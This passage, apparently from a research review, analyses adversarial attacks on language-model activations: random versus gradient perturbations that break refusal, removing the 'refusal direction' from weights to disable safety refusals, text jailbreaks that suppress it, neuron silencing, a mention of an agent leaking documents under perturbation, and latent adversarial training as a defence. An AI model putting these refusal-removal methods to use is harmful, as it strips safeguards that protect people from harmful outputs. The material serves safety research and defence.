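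The law held under several variations. If the attacker could change only a random fraction f of the entries, or needed one perturbation to work in n contexts at once, the controllable length was κ·f·a/n. In the smallest Pythia model, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between the perturbation and the target had no visible effect. With 2,000 tokens in between, one perturbed activation still controlled about 8 tokens of output.

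The published version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), also compares perturbing activations with replacing input tokens. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker had to replace about 8 tokens to control one token of output. One token's activation therefore gave about 200 times as much control as the token itself. Tokens were more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits to control one output bit, compared with 22 for activations. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model saw only activations that came from real tokens. The search chose each replacement in turn without revising earlier ones, so a better search might need fewer than 8 tokens.

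These experiments set no limit on the perturbation's length, so they measure how many numbers an attacker has to control but not how much those numbers have to change. The 25 changes that produced "turtle" form a vector about 18 units long, but Fort gives no embedding length to compare it with. The 2023 version leaves length-limited attacks to later work.

### Does dimension explain the vulnerability?

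Fort's explanation is that the input has far more dimensions than the output. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers, but a classifier may sort it into only ten classes, so the regions of all ten classes can lie close to almost any image. With a language model, the experimenter can vary the size of both the input and the output, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the target. Activation attacks stopped working once the target held more than about one twentieth as many bits as the attacker controlled, whatever the absolute numbers.

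This fits the theory but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations, because in many systems the number of conditions one can satisfy grows in proportion to the number of free variables. The theory implies a limit of one input bit per output bit, but it doesn't predict the factor of about 20.

Salvatore and colleagues later based the explanation on the size of each class rather than the size of the input. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat". In an ordinary classifier, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class occupied roughly 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension is close to every image, including pictures of dogs. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as the theory predicts.

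Part of this correlation may come from the way dimension was measured. The search for points in each set started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a tiny change, and the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise they started from. A high measured dimension could then be a result of the vulnerability as well as a cause.

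Their simplified geometric model also overestimates distances. It puts a random image about 22 units from a class with few dimensions and about 7 units from a class with the full number, but the attacks in their experiments could move an image by at most 1.7 units. The number of dimensions plausibly explains why small perturbations can reach so many outputs, but nobody has shown that it predicts how large a perturbation needs to be, which is the more important question for refusal.

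### Random and gradient perturbations on the same requests

Gu and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation directly. They took the first 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and perturbed one layer at a time. Each perturbation had the same mean and standard deviation across its entries as the activation it was added to. For a fixed number of entries, these two values determine a vector's length, so every perturbation had a relative norm of exactly 1.

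For the gradient version, they computed the gradient of the loss on a short harmful opening, kept only the sign of each entry, and rescaled the result to the same length. The table gives the share of requests that their judge rated as answered harmfully.

| Model | Most vulnerable layer: random | Most vulnerable layer: gradient | Any layer: random | Any layer: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
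| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |

The "any layer" columns count a request as broken if it failed at even one layer. Their values are all so close to 100% that they barely differ between methods, so the figures for the most vulnerable layer are more informative.

The exception is the Llama base model, which has had no safety training and answered 49% of requests without perturbation. It refuses so little that a small fall under the gradient attack isn't surprising, and the fall is well within the variation between random seeds. The two instruction-tuned models also answered some requests without perturbation, 11% for Qwen and 18% for Llama. If the table's rates include these requests, the random perturbation added 23 percentage points on Llama-Instruct and the gradient attack added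 64.

The choice of objective mattered as much as having a gradient. When Gu and colleagues based the objective on the opening of a refusal instead of a harmful answer, the success rate on Qwen-Instruct fell to 28%, well below the rate for random noise. They attribute this to safety training, which they think makes the loss steeper around harmful answers.

A sign error in the formula is another possibility. As printed, the attack adds the gradient of the loss, which for small steps makes the harmful opening less likely. If the code subtracts the gradient instead, the main attack works as intended, but the refusal version pushes the model towards refusing. That would explain why the refusal version did worse than noise on Qwen, though it did slightly better than noise on Llama-Instruct.

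Gu and colleagues also combined the random perturbation with a short run of GCG, a standard token search. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone broke 14% of requests and the combination broke 93%. Random noise alone had already broken 92% to 96% by the same any-layer count, so the token search seems to have added nothing for this model, although they conclude that the two attacks reinforce each other.

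### Why the random rates are so high

Random vectors broke only 4.6% of Llama3.1-8B's refusals in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm | 0.75 | 1 |
| Layer | middle | the worst of all layers, or any layer |
| Random draws | 1,000 vectors | one main seed |
| Harmful answers without perturbation | 0% | 18% |
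| Check on the judge | humans confirmed 94 of 100 flagged answers | judge matched human labels on 79 of 100 answers |

The extra length explains part of the gap. Under the flat-boundary model, a failure rate of 4.6% at a relative norm of 0.75 would rise to about 10% at a relative norm of 1.

Much of the any-layer rate comes from giving each request a chance to fail at every layer. If the judge flagged an answer 5% of the time at each of 32 layers, and the layers were independent, 81% of requests would count as broken. The actual inflation is smaller, because a request that broke at one layer tended to break at many others. Choosing the worst layer after seeing the results has a milder effect. A rate near 40% on 100 requests has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest measured rate among several similar layers will usually be a few points above that layer's true rate.

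The judge is probably another reason. Its error rate of 21% is high compared with the rates in Korznikov and colleagues' study, although Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were false alarms. The only successful attack they print in full is a single sentence that announces instructions without giving any. Korznikov and colleagues' human annotators might have labelled it differently.

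Gu and colleagues also added noise before every generated token, and success rose as answers grew from 20 to 100 tokens. This helps explain why their effects are so much larger than those in plateau experiments, which mostly perturbed a single token. It can't explain why their results differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues, who also perturbed every token.

Using a single seed makes the rates uncertain without biasing them in a particular direction. With three different seeds, random noise broke 42%, 56% and 65% of requests at Llama-Instruct's most vulnerable layer. The main seed happened to give the lowest rate. The gradient's advantage over random noise shrinks from 41 points to 17 if the highest rate is used instead.

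Finally, Gu and colleagues used perplexity to check whether the perturbed text was fluent. On Qwen-Instruct, the average rose from 4.0 to 7.8, which suggests mostly readable text. On Llama-Instruct, it fell from 886 to 702. The Llama numbers are hard to interpret because ordinary refusals should have far lower perplexity than either.

### One gradient step is a weak attack

Gu and colleagues took only one step, and a gradient describes the model accurately only near the starting point. A perturbation of the same length as the activation goes far beyond that region, especially if the activation starts on a plateau. PGD would recompute the gradient along the way and could stop at a shorter length if that worked better. Keeping only the gradient's signs also weakens the perturbation. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the sign vector has a cosine similarity of about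 0.8 with the gradient, so it loses about a fifth of the first-order effect at a given L2 length.

At this length, optimisation therefore seems to add at least the measured 29 points on Qwen-Instruct and 41 on Llama-Instruct, subject to the uncertainty about seeds.

Gu and colleagues also plotted the loss on the model's original answer along each kind of direction, using 20 prompts on Llama-3.2-3B. The loss rose about 2.4 times as steeply along the gradient direction as along the random one. If the loss were linear in the model's 3,072-dimensional activations, the ratio would typically be about 55. But they measured the slopes at the lowest point of the plotted surface, where slopes are small in every direction, and they had computed the gradient for a different loss. The factor of 2.4 is therefore a poor estimate of how much more sensitive the model is to its worst direction than to a random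 one.

### Other matched comparisons

Bosco and Srinivasan varied the length of the perturbation as well as its direction. In RWKV-6, a language model without attention, they compared a refusal direction with a random one at the same lengths relative to the local activation. At the points where parts of a layer write into the residual stream, the refusal direction changed behaviour at a fraction of the activation's length, while the random direction did not. In the residual stream itself, neither direction had any effect even at four times the activation's length, and the text stayed coherent.

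That null result covers only the directions they tried. A refusal direction estimated from examples is an informed guess, and a gradient search at the same point might find a perturbation that works. The result also shows that architectures differ a lot in how well they tolerate large perturbations, since a relative norm of 2 made some transformers incoherent.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) compares removing the refusal direction with removing a random one in a model with 320 billion parameters. Removing the random direction left the refusal rate on harmful requests at 92%, while removing the refusal direction lowered it to 19%. Both edits remove one direction, but they are not matched for size. A random direction typically carries only a tiny share of an activation's length, so removing it barely changes the activation.

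Some of the most carefully designed experiments use token attacks. Chan and colleagues compared each replacement their attack made with a random token at the same position, in six small models and at two replacement rates. The attack did more damage than the random tokens in every case, and in GPT-2 it raised the loss about 1.6 times as much. The modest ratio is understandable, because a random token is already a large change to the input and the attack could choose only from a shortlist.

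Random perturbations sometimes reproduce most of an attack's apparent effect. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) studies an attack that splits the same text into unusual tokens. With normal tokenisation, a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's activations) separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Its accuracy on harmful prompts fell to 60% with random splits of the same depth, and below chance with optimised splits. A second probe, for the prompt's topic, did no worse with optimised splits than with random ones. The search therefore affected the refusal signal specifically, but without the random control, the whole fall from 100% would have seemed to come from optimisation.

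### What a fair comparison would report

The basic result should be a plot of failure rate against relative norm, with one curve for random perturbations and one for optimised ones. Testing at a single norm can hide most of the difference between them. Suppose the nearest boundary is at a relative norm of 0.02, roughly the value the flat-boundary model gives for Korznikov and colleagues' 4.6%. An ideal optimiser would break refusal at any norm above 0.02, while isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions would break it in about 0.5% of draws at a norm of 0.5 and 10% at a norm of 1. An experiment that starts at a relative norm of 1 would miss the whole range in which optimised perturbations work and random ones almost never do.

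The experimenter should measure both curves at the same layer and token positions, with the same requests and judge, and should choose the layer before seeing the results. The random curve needs many draws of both isotropic and covariance-matched noise. The optimised curve needs repeated gradient steps and several starting points. It also needs more than one objective, because Gu and colleagues' refusal objective made a gradient attack look weaker than noise. If the optimiser still fails without a length limit, the search is probably at fault, because Schwinn and colleagues often succeeded without one.

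The experimenter also has to decide whether to optimise a new perturbation for each request or a single one for all of them. Korznikov and colleagues reused each random vector across all requests, so the closest counterpart is a single optimised vector. Schwinn and colleagues tested both kinds. A perturbation they optimised on half of the requests succeeded on nearly all of the others, at least when they counted a success in any response during the search.

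At every perturbation length, the report should give the shares of answers that refuse, comply or make no sense, along with the same shares without perturbation. Human annotators should check a sample from each curve, because a judge may make different errors on noisy text than on fluent text that an optimiser has steered.

The most useful summary would be the ratio between the lengths at which the random and optimised curves reach the same failure rate. A threshold of 5% is more practical than the 50% that would be natural for the optimised curve, because random noise may make the text incoherent before half of requests fail. With a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions, isotropic noise would reach a 5% failure rate at about 39 times the worst-case length. A much smaller ratio would mean either that the boundary curves around the activation or that the optimiser is weak. Running a stronger optimiser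 would help to show which.

None of the comparisons above provides both curves for refusal. Gu and colleagues used a gradient at one length, Bosco and Srinivasan varied the length but used a fixed direction, and Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on length. The minimum length at which an optimised perturbation can break refusal is therefore much less certain than the existence of such perturbations.

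## Why refusal offers a small target

In the chat models that researchers have examined, refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. Isotropic noise is spread across all of them, so almost none of it lies along the refusal direction, and it disturbs refusal very little for its size. Someone who has estimated that direction can put the whole perturbation along it.

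### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and for each formatting token after the instruction, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which gave one candidate vector per layer and token position. They kept the candidate that worked best on a small validation set. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and neither was supposed to change much else. No step needs a gradient, but the vector is still an optimised perturbation because it was selected for its effect on refusal.

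Call the chosen vector r, and let r̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The component of an activation x along this direction is the number r̂ᵀx, and removing it gives

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

Since r̂ᵀr̂ = 1, the new activation satisfies r̂ᵀx′ = r̂ᵀx − r̂ᵀx = 0. It has no component along r̂, and its components perpendicular to r̂ are unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied this change at every layer and token so that no layer could restore the component along r̂.

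The experiments covered 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, but answered most of them once the refusal direction r was removed. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that refusal needs the direction and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal.

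Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights to remove the direction, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the activations, and tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The three Qwen models answered 78% to 84% of them, compared with 7% to 9.5% before the edit. The three Llama-2 models answered only 4% to 23% with their default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but 61% to 80% without it. Someone who runs the model can leave the system prompt out. Still, the result means these models could refuse without the direction.

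General ability barely declined. On tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored within the 99% confidence interval of its original score. But the largest model of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This may be because the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse.

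Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and don't claim to know what the direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

### How much of a random vector lies along one direction

In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/64, or 1.6%, along any fixed direction, including the refusal direction, whereas r̂ lies entirely along the refusal direction.

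Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by a vector of relative norm 0.2. Isotropic noise of relative norm 0.75 typically moves an activation by 0.75/64, or 0.012, along that vector's direction. This is about 6% of the gap, and half the time the movement is away from the harmless side. Subtracting the difference vector, which is about a quarter as long as the noise, crosses the whole gap.

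Removing the direction r̂ from an activation x changes x by a vector of length |r̂ᵀx|. Divided by the norm of x, this length is the absolute value of the cosine between x and r̂, which is about 0.016 for a random direction.

Refusal's dependence on one direction explains the ratio between the lengths that random and chosen perturbations need to cross the refusal boundary. It doesn't by itself make the chosen perturbation short. If harmful requests lay very far from the boundary, even a perfectly aimed perturbation would have to be long.

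If the refusal mechanism occupies k dimensions of a d-dimensional activation space instead of one, a random unit vector's projection onto those dimensions typically has length √(k/d). For d = 4,096, that is 3.5% of the vector's length for k = 5 and 11% for k = 50. The mechanism would have to span many more dimensions before most of a random vector's length fell within it.

### Is one direction enough?

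The difference of means is a good direction to attack, but gradient search can find better ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to adjust a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. The resulting directions worked about as well as the difference of means when removed, and better on average when subtracted at a single layer. They also cut the loss on TruthfulQA by an average of 40%.

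They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A concept cone contains every weighted sum, with no negative weights, of a few vectors at right angles to one another, and every such sum must control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the least effective ones did worse as the number of dimensions rose, and this decline was faster in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, adding dimensions stopped helping after four.

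Vectors at right angles can still act on the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such vector, the other often appeared less strongly in later layers. They searched again with a penalty for this interference and found several directions that hardly affected each other. Each broke refusal far more often than random vectors did, although the directions found later were weaker. Removing several of them together from Gemma-2-2B broke more refusals than removing any one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. Refusal therefore seems to depend on several partly separate directions. However, the target answers for the search came from the model under the original difference-of-means perturbation, which may have biased the search toward directions with similar effects.

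One direction can be enough to control refusal even if several exist. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For requests that the models refuse because of safety training, a single direction gave nearly as much control as five, and different ways of estimating it often worked about equally well.

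When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even a five-dimensional subspace built from examples of ordinary refusals didn't control the behaviour. Removing the subspace had little effect in Llama, and removing several dimensions damaged the text in Qwen. So the narrowness is specific to refusal from safety training and doesn't extend to declining in general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) is consistent with this. Activations from refusals of harmful requests had more of their variance in one leading component, while those from mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed more components to reach 80% of the variance. However, variance only describes where activations lie, not what causes the refusal.

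Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals, such as whether it mentioned illegality or said that it isn't human.

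The directions differed much more in their effects when they were removed. The table shows the share of refusals that changed to another kind of response when Joad and colleagues removed a single direction.

| Examples used to estimate the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general set of unsafe requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

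The paper states that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma. The result for the mixture is easier to interpret. One dimension was enough to break most refusals, as long as it was derived from varied examples.

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models within seconds, and removing these subspaces worked better than removing ones found by other methods. How the subspaces found by different methods relate to one another is still unknown.

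### What several directions do to the odds

The flat-boundary model gives a rough estimate of how much the extra directions increase the chance that random noise breaks refusal. Let r now be the length of the shortest push that breaks refusal, with d = 4,096. Isotropic noise of length 20r breaks refusal in 0.07% of draws if there is one effective direction, and in about 0.34% if there are five equally effective directions at right angles to each other.

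Noise is more likely to break refusal if any direction in a cone can do so, rather than just one. If refusal fails whenever the noise has a component of at least r along any direction in a five-dimensional cone, it fails in about 1.5% of draws, 22 times the rate for one direction. This estimate is probably too high, because directions near the edge of a real cone have weaker effects. The rate also depends strongly on the length of the noise, and when the noise is only ten times as long as r, refusal fails in about one draw in a hundred million.

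With a five-dimensional cone rather than a single flat boundary, the 4.6% failure rate that Korznikov and colleagues measured would put the boundary at a relative norm of about 0.03 instead of 0.02. Their random vectors would still be more than 20 times as long as the best chosen vector.

### Text attacks and the same direction

Someone who can only type a prompt can't add a vector to the activations, but the prompt may have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues found one example, using a single optimised string of tokens in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. When they appended the string to 128 harmful instructions, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions. A random string of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the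 optimised string.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, using four kinds of text attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: a gradient-guided token search, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm and templates written by people. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the change in activation between the original and the altered request. At most layers, this average change aligned far more closely with the opposite of the refusal direction than with a baseline direction from a random split of the prompts.

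Yu and colleagues then reran the successful attacks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for unaltered harmful requests. Attack success fell sharply for all four methods. They conclude that the attacks all work by suppressing this component.

The restoration test is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it might therefore defeat an attack that had worked in some other way. Scores on a test of general conversation hardly changed, which suggests that the models hadn't started to refuse everything. However, the paper's table labels those scores as results of removing the direction, not restoring it.

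*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account by separating a harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, measured at a formatting token after it. In Llama-3.1-8B the two are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late layers. A role-play attack suppressed refusal but left harmfulness high. Having another model rewrite the request suppressed harmfulness but left refusal high, and hiding the request in code suppressed both.

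The rewriting attack shows that text attacks can succeed without suppressing the refusal direction. This may still be consistent with the results of Yu and colleagues, who measured their direction at the last token of the user's turn. Their direction may therefore be closer to what Chua and colleagues call harmfulness.

Other work also finds that attacks share a tendency but vary considerably. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), every text attack weakened the parts of the model that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement, but by different amounts. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) used 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods to train probes that predict an attempt's success from the prompt's activations. The probes did well on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but how well they did on other kinds depended on the attack family. Perturbations based on non-linear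 probes also changed compliance more than those based on linear probes, which a single fixed direction wouldn't explain.

Text can also suppress refusal directions other than the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of tokens to suppress one of their independent directions. The strings bypassed refusal on 36% of requests, about as often as removing that direction from the activations did.

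### Does removing the direction approximate the worst case?

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the most damaging perturbation. They use removal when they train models to resist attacks because it takes less compute than a gradient search. To test the claim, they added perturbations of length 1 to the activations and scored how strongly the model favored a refusal over a compliant answer. For each request, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the most damaging of the 100 vectors.

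A vector can beat 99 random vectors and still be far from the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only 0.04 with the worst-case direction, so a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would usually rank first. The printed formulas also add the refusal direction where the argument calls for removing it, and the safety score falls when refusal becomes more likely. These may be sign errors in the notation, but as written, the test measures a push towards refusal.

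The attack rates are better evidence that removal is powerful. On the models before any extra training, it succeeded more often than all four text attacks:

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 28.7% | 61.4% | 92.8% |

Removing the difference-of-means direction is not the worst-case perturbation. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient search to find directions that were more effective to subtract, and a different perturbation for each request could be more effective still.

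Setting the component to zero can also push a model off distribution, meaning into activations unlike those it normally computes. In Llama-3-8B, activations for harmless requests are not centred on zero along the refusal direction. Zero is then an unusual value even for a harmless request, and it may not stop the model from refusing. In early small-scale experiments, Yu and colleagues saw performance drop significantly. They therefore moved the component to its average for harmless requests instead:

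x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂m,

where m is the average of r̂ᵀx over harmless requests. In Gemma-2B, one of the models that Arditi and colleagues had used, m is much closer to zero, so the correction matters less. This may be part of the reason why they saw so little damage, but it can't be all of it, because they also tested Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer, where Arditi and colleagues used one direction throughout, and that difference could matter too.

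### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Separate evidence comes from neurons, the individual units in a layer's feed-forward network. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ran Qwen3-4B on harmful requests and on copies with letters swapped in the key words. They scored each neuron by multiplying how much its activity changed between the two versions by how strongly its vector favours refusing words over compliant ones as the first word of the answer.

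Silencing the 50 highest-scoring neurons, out of 350,208, reduced the model's preference for a refusing first word by 64%. Silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Fifty neurons picked at random from the whole model would include, on average, only 0.007 of the 50 highest-scoring ones, so random damage to neurons hits this target even less than isotropic noise hits a single direction.

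Silencing the neurons mostly changed the wording of the model's responses. On 520 harmful requests, it changed the form of the response in 80% of cases, but only 3 responses were harmful answers, and all 3 carried disclaimers. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the act was illegal or dangerous. A search for refusal phrases could easily have counted many of these warnings as successful attacks.

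Liu and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance on the prompts they had used to find the neurons, which fits poorly with 3 out of 520. The test used only the first 60 tokens of each answer, so it may have counted as compliance responses that opened without a refusal but gave no harmful help.

Models differ widely in how much refusal depends on a few neurons. Silencing 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusing by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Yet removing a single direction breaks refusal in Gemma 2 models. Many neurons can contribute to one direction, so a behaviour may be spread across neurons and still depend on a single direction in activation space.

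### Is refusal typical of safety behaviour?

The geometry of refusal may not generalise to honesty or to how models behave as agents. Liu and colleagues applied their method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Sycophancy was about as concentrated as refusal, and silencing 50 neurons reduced the relevant preference by 80%. Silencing the highest-scoring neurons had no effect on factual recall, mathematics, step-by-step reasoning, code, tool use or choice of language.

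Those zeros don't show that the behaviours are spread over many directions. Adding one direction switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, although silencing neurons had failed to do so with every set tested. For mathematics, however, adding a single direction also failed, even when it was estimated differently.

Honesty may not be a single target, since silencing neurons from the same group made the small Qwen3.5-2B model more truthful in one situation and less truthful in another. Silencing 20 neurons stopped the model from abandoning correct answers when a user objected, which it had done on 11 of 30 questions. But silencing 10 neurons from that group also stopped it from correcting false claims in a user's question, and its success rate on 200 prompts fell from 51.5% to zero.

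The directions for sycophancy and refusal also overlap. Across nine models, Liu and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.37 between them, over 20 times what is typical of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A perturbation aimed at refusal could therefore change sycophancy too. Some of the overlap may come from how the researchers defined the directions, since both contrast words of agreement with words of disagreement or refusal.

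There is much less evidence on agents. The tool-use test measured whether the model produced a tool call, not whether it used tools harmfully. The closest result is the earlier experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, where the model leaked documents about twice as often with a strong random vector subtracted as with the same vector added. One vector in one scenario can't establish how many directions have such an effect, but the size of the difference is a reason not to assume that agents' behavior tolerates noise as well as refusal does.

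## Training models against perturbed activations

Pushing a model's activations in a particular direction can make it stop refusing, so a developer can apply such pushes during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Models trained this way resist jailbreak prompts better, but they don't reliably resist perturbations of their activations. Removing the refusal direction from the original Llama-3-8B succeeded as an attack 53% of the time. It still succeeded 45% of the time after training with one such method, but only 10% of the time after training with a method that removed the direction during training.

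### How latent adversarial training works

Adversarial training means finding inputs that make a model fail and training the model to behave well on them. Searching over text is slow, so latent adversarial training (LAT) searches among perturbations of the activations instead. One round has four steps:

1. Split the network at some layer. The part before the split, f, turns a text x into activations f(x), and the part after it, g, turns those activations into an output.
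2. With the weights fixed, use PGD to look for the perturbation δ, of length at most ε, that makes the output worst.
3. With δ fixed, adjust the weights so that the model gives the right output despite it.
4. Train on ordinary requests without any perturbation, so that the model stays useful.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write steps 2 and 3 as a single problem:

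min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

Here yᵢ is the correct output for the text xᵢ, L is the loss, and θ is the weights of both parts of the network. The inner maximum is the search for a damaging perturbation, and the outer minimum is the training. The formula omits step 4, which later versions add as a separate loss.

This version of LAT is untargeted. The perturbation only has to make the right answer less likely, which it can do by causing gibberish as well as by causing a harmful answer. In targeted LAT, the inner step makes a particular bad answer ỹ likely by choosing δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). The outer step still trains the model towards the right answer y.

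Casper and colleagues want models to cope with inputs that developers failed to anticipate, such as new jailbreaks or trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and a particular input sets off). They perturb activations because this may trigger a failure without anyone having to find the text that causes it. They state that the threat they have in mind is not an attacker with access to activations.

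The reasoning is sound if the text attack moves the activations by no more than ε, since a model that behaves well under every permitted δ then also behaves well under that text. However, a jailbreak prompt can move activations much further, and it usually adds tokens too. Many permitted perturbations also match no text, so the method may train the model on cases that no prompt can produce. PGD can also miss the worst perturbation, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour even within ε.

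Casper and colleagues found the size limit ε hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way. One reason is that ε is an absolute length. Since layer normalisation removes differences in scale, a model could in theory satisfy the objective by increasing the norm of its activations, which shrinks every permitted perturbation relative to them. Anyone measuring a LAT model's robustness should therefore report relative norms and remeasure the activations after training.

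### Random perturbations as a training control

If training only needs to expose a model to disturbed activations, random noise should work as well as optimised perturbations. Casper and colleagues tested this by training some models with random perturbations of the same norm as LAT's.

Under the flat-boundary model, random noise should be a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. To refuse under every perturbation of length up to ε, a model has to keep its activation at least ε from the boundary. Against random noise of length ε in 4,096 dimensions, a distance of about 5% of ε is enough for the model to refuse in 99.9% of draws. Beyond that distance, the noise causes almost no errors for training to correct. Noise would have to be about 21 times as long to require the same margin as LAT, and noise that long might well make the text incoherent.

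In image classification, LAT clearly did better than noise. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 classifier, then trained it further on clean images with each method at several perturbation sizes. They plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack, and LAT produced all the best trade-offs, both for 18 attacks that no model had trained on and for the trojans. The paper gives numbers only for the comparison with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the pixels. LAT improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, and by 1.5% more for trojans triggered by a natural feature.

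The differences were much smaller in text classification, where the model had to detect descriptions of people being injured. On adversarial texts written by people, LAT's improvement was 1.1% greater than adversarial training's, and on trojans it was 1.0% greater. LAT did best where the trade-off between clean and robust performance was most balanced. At other points on the trade-off curve, the other methods, including random noise, sometimes matched or beat it.

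The results may differ between images and text because of the layers that the methods perturbed. In the image classifier, LAT perturbed activations after all the convolutional blocks, far from the pixels. In the text classifier, it perturbed layer 3 of 24, only a few layers after the embeddings that adversarial training perturbed. Casper and colleagues also tried several layers for LAT and kept one that gave good results. Adversarial training on inputs doesn't have that option, which could account for an advantage of 1% by itself.

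Results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on good text, bad text and eight trojans, then used each method to fine-tune it on good text only. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful answers, LAT made the model forget the bad text better than adversarial training did. On a dataset from Anthropic, the methods did not clearly differ on this measure. Against the same eight trojans, LAT did better with Anthropic's dataset, while adversarial training did better with BeaverTails. Each of the three methods, including training with random noise, strengthened a trojan in some runs.

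The evidence that optimised perturbations work better than random ones is therefore strong for images but weak for language. None of these experiments perturbed activations at test time, so they can't confirm the margins that the flat-boundary model predicts.

### Perturbations aimed at the wrong model

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the direction of training perturbations matters. They estimate that eight steps of PGD account for about two thirds of LAT's computation. To reduce this, they searched for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then trained the full model against those perturbations.

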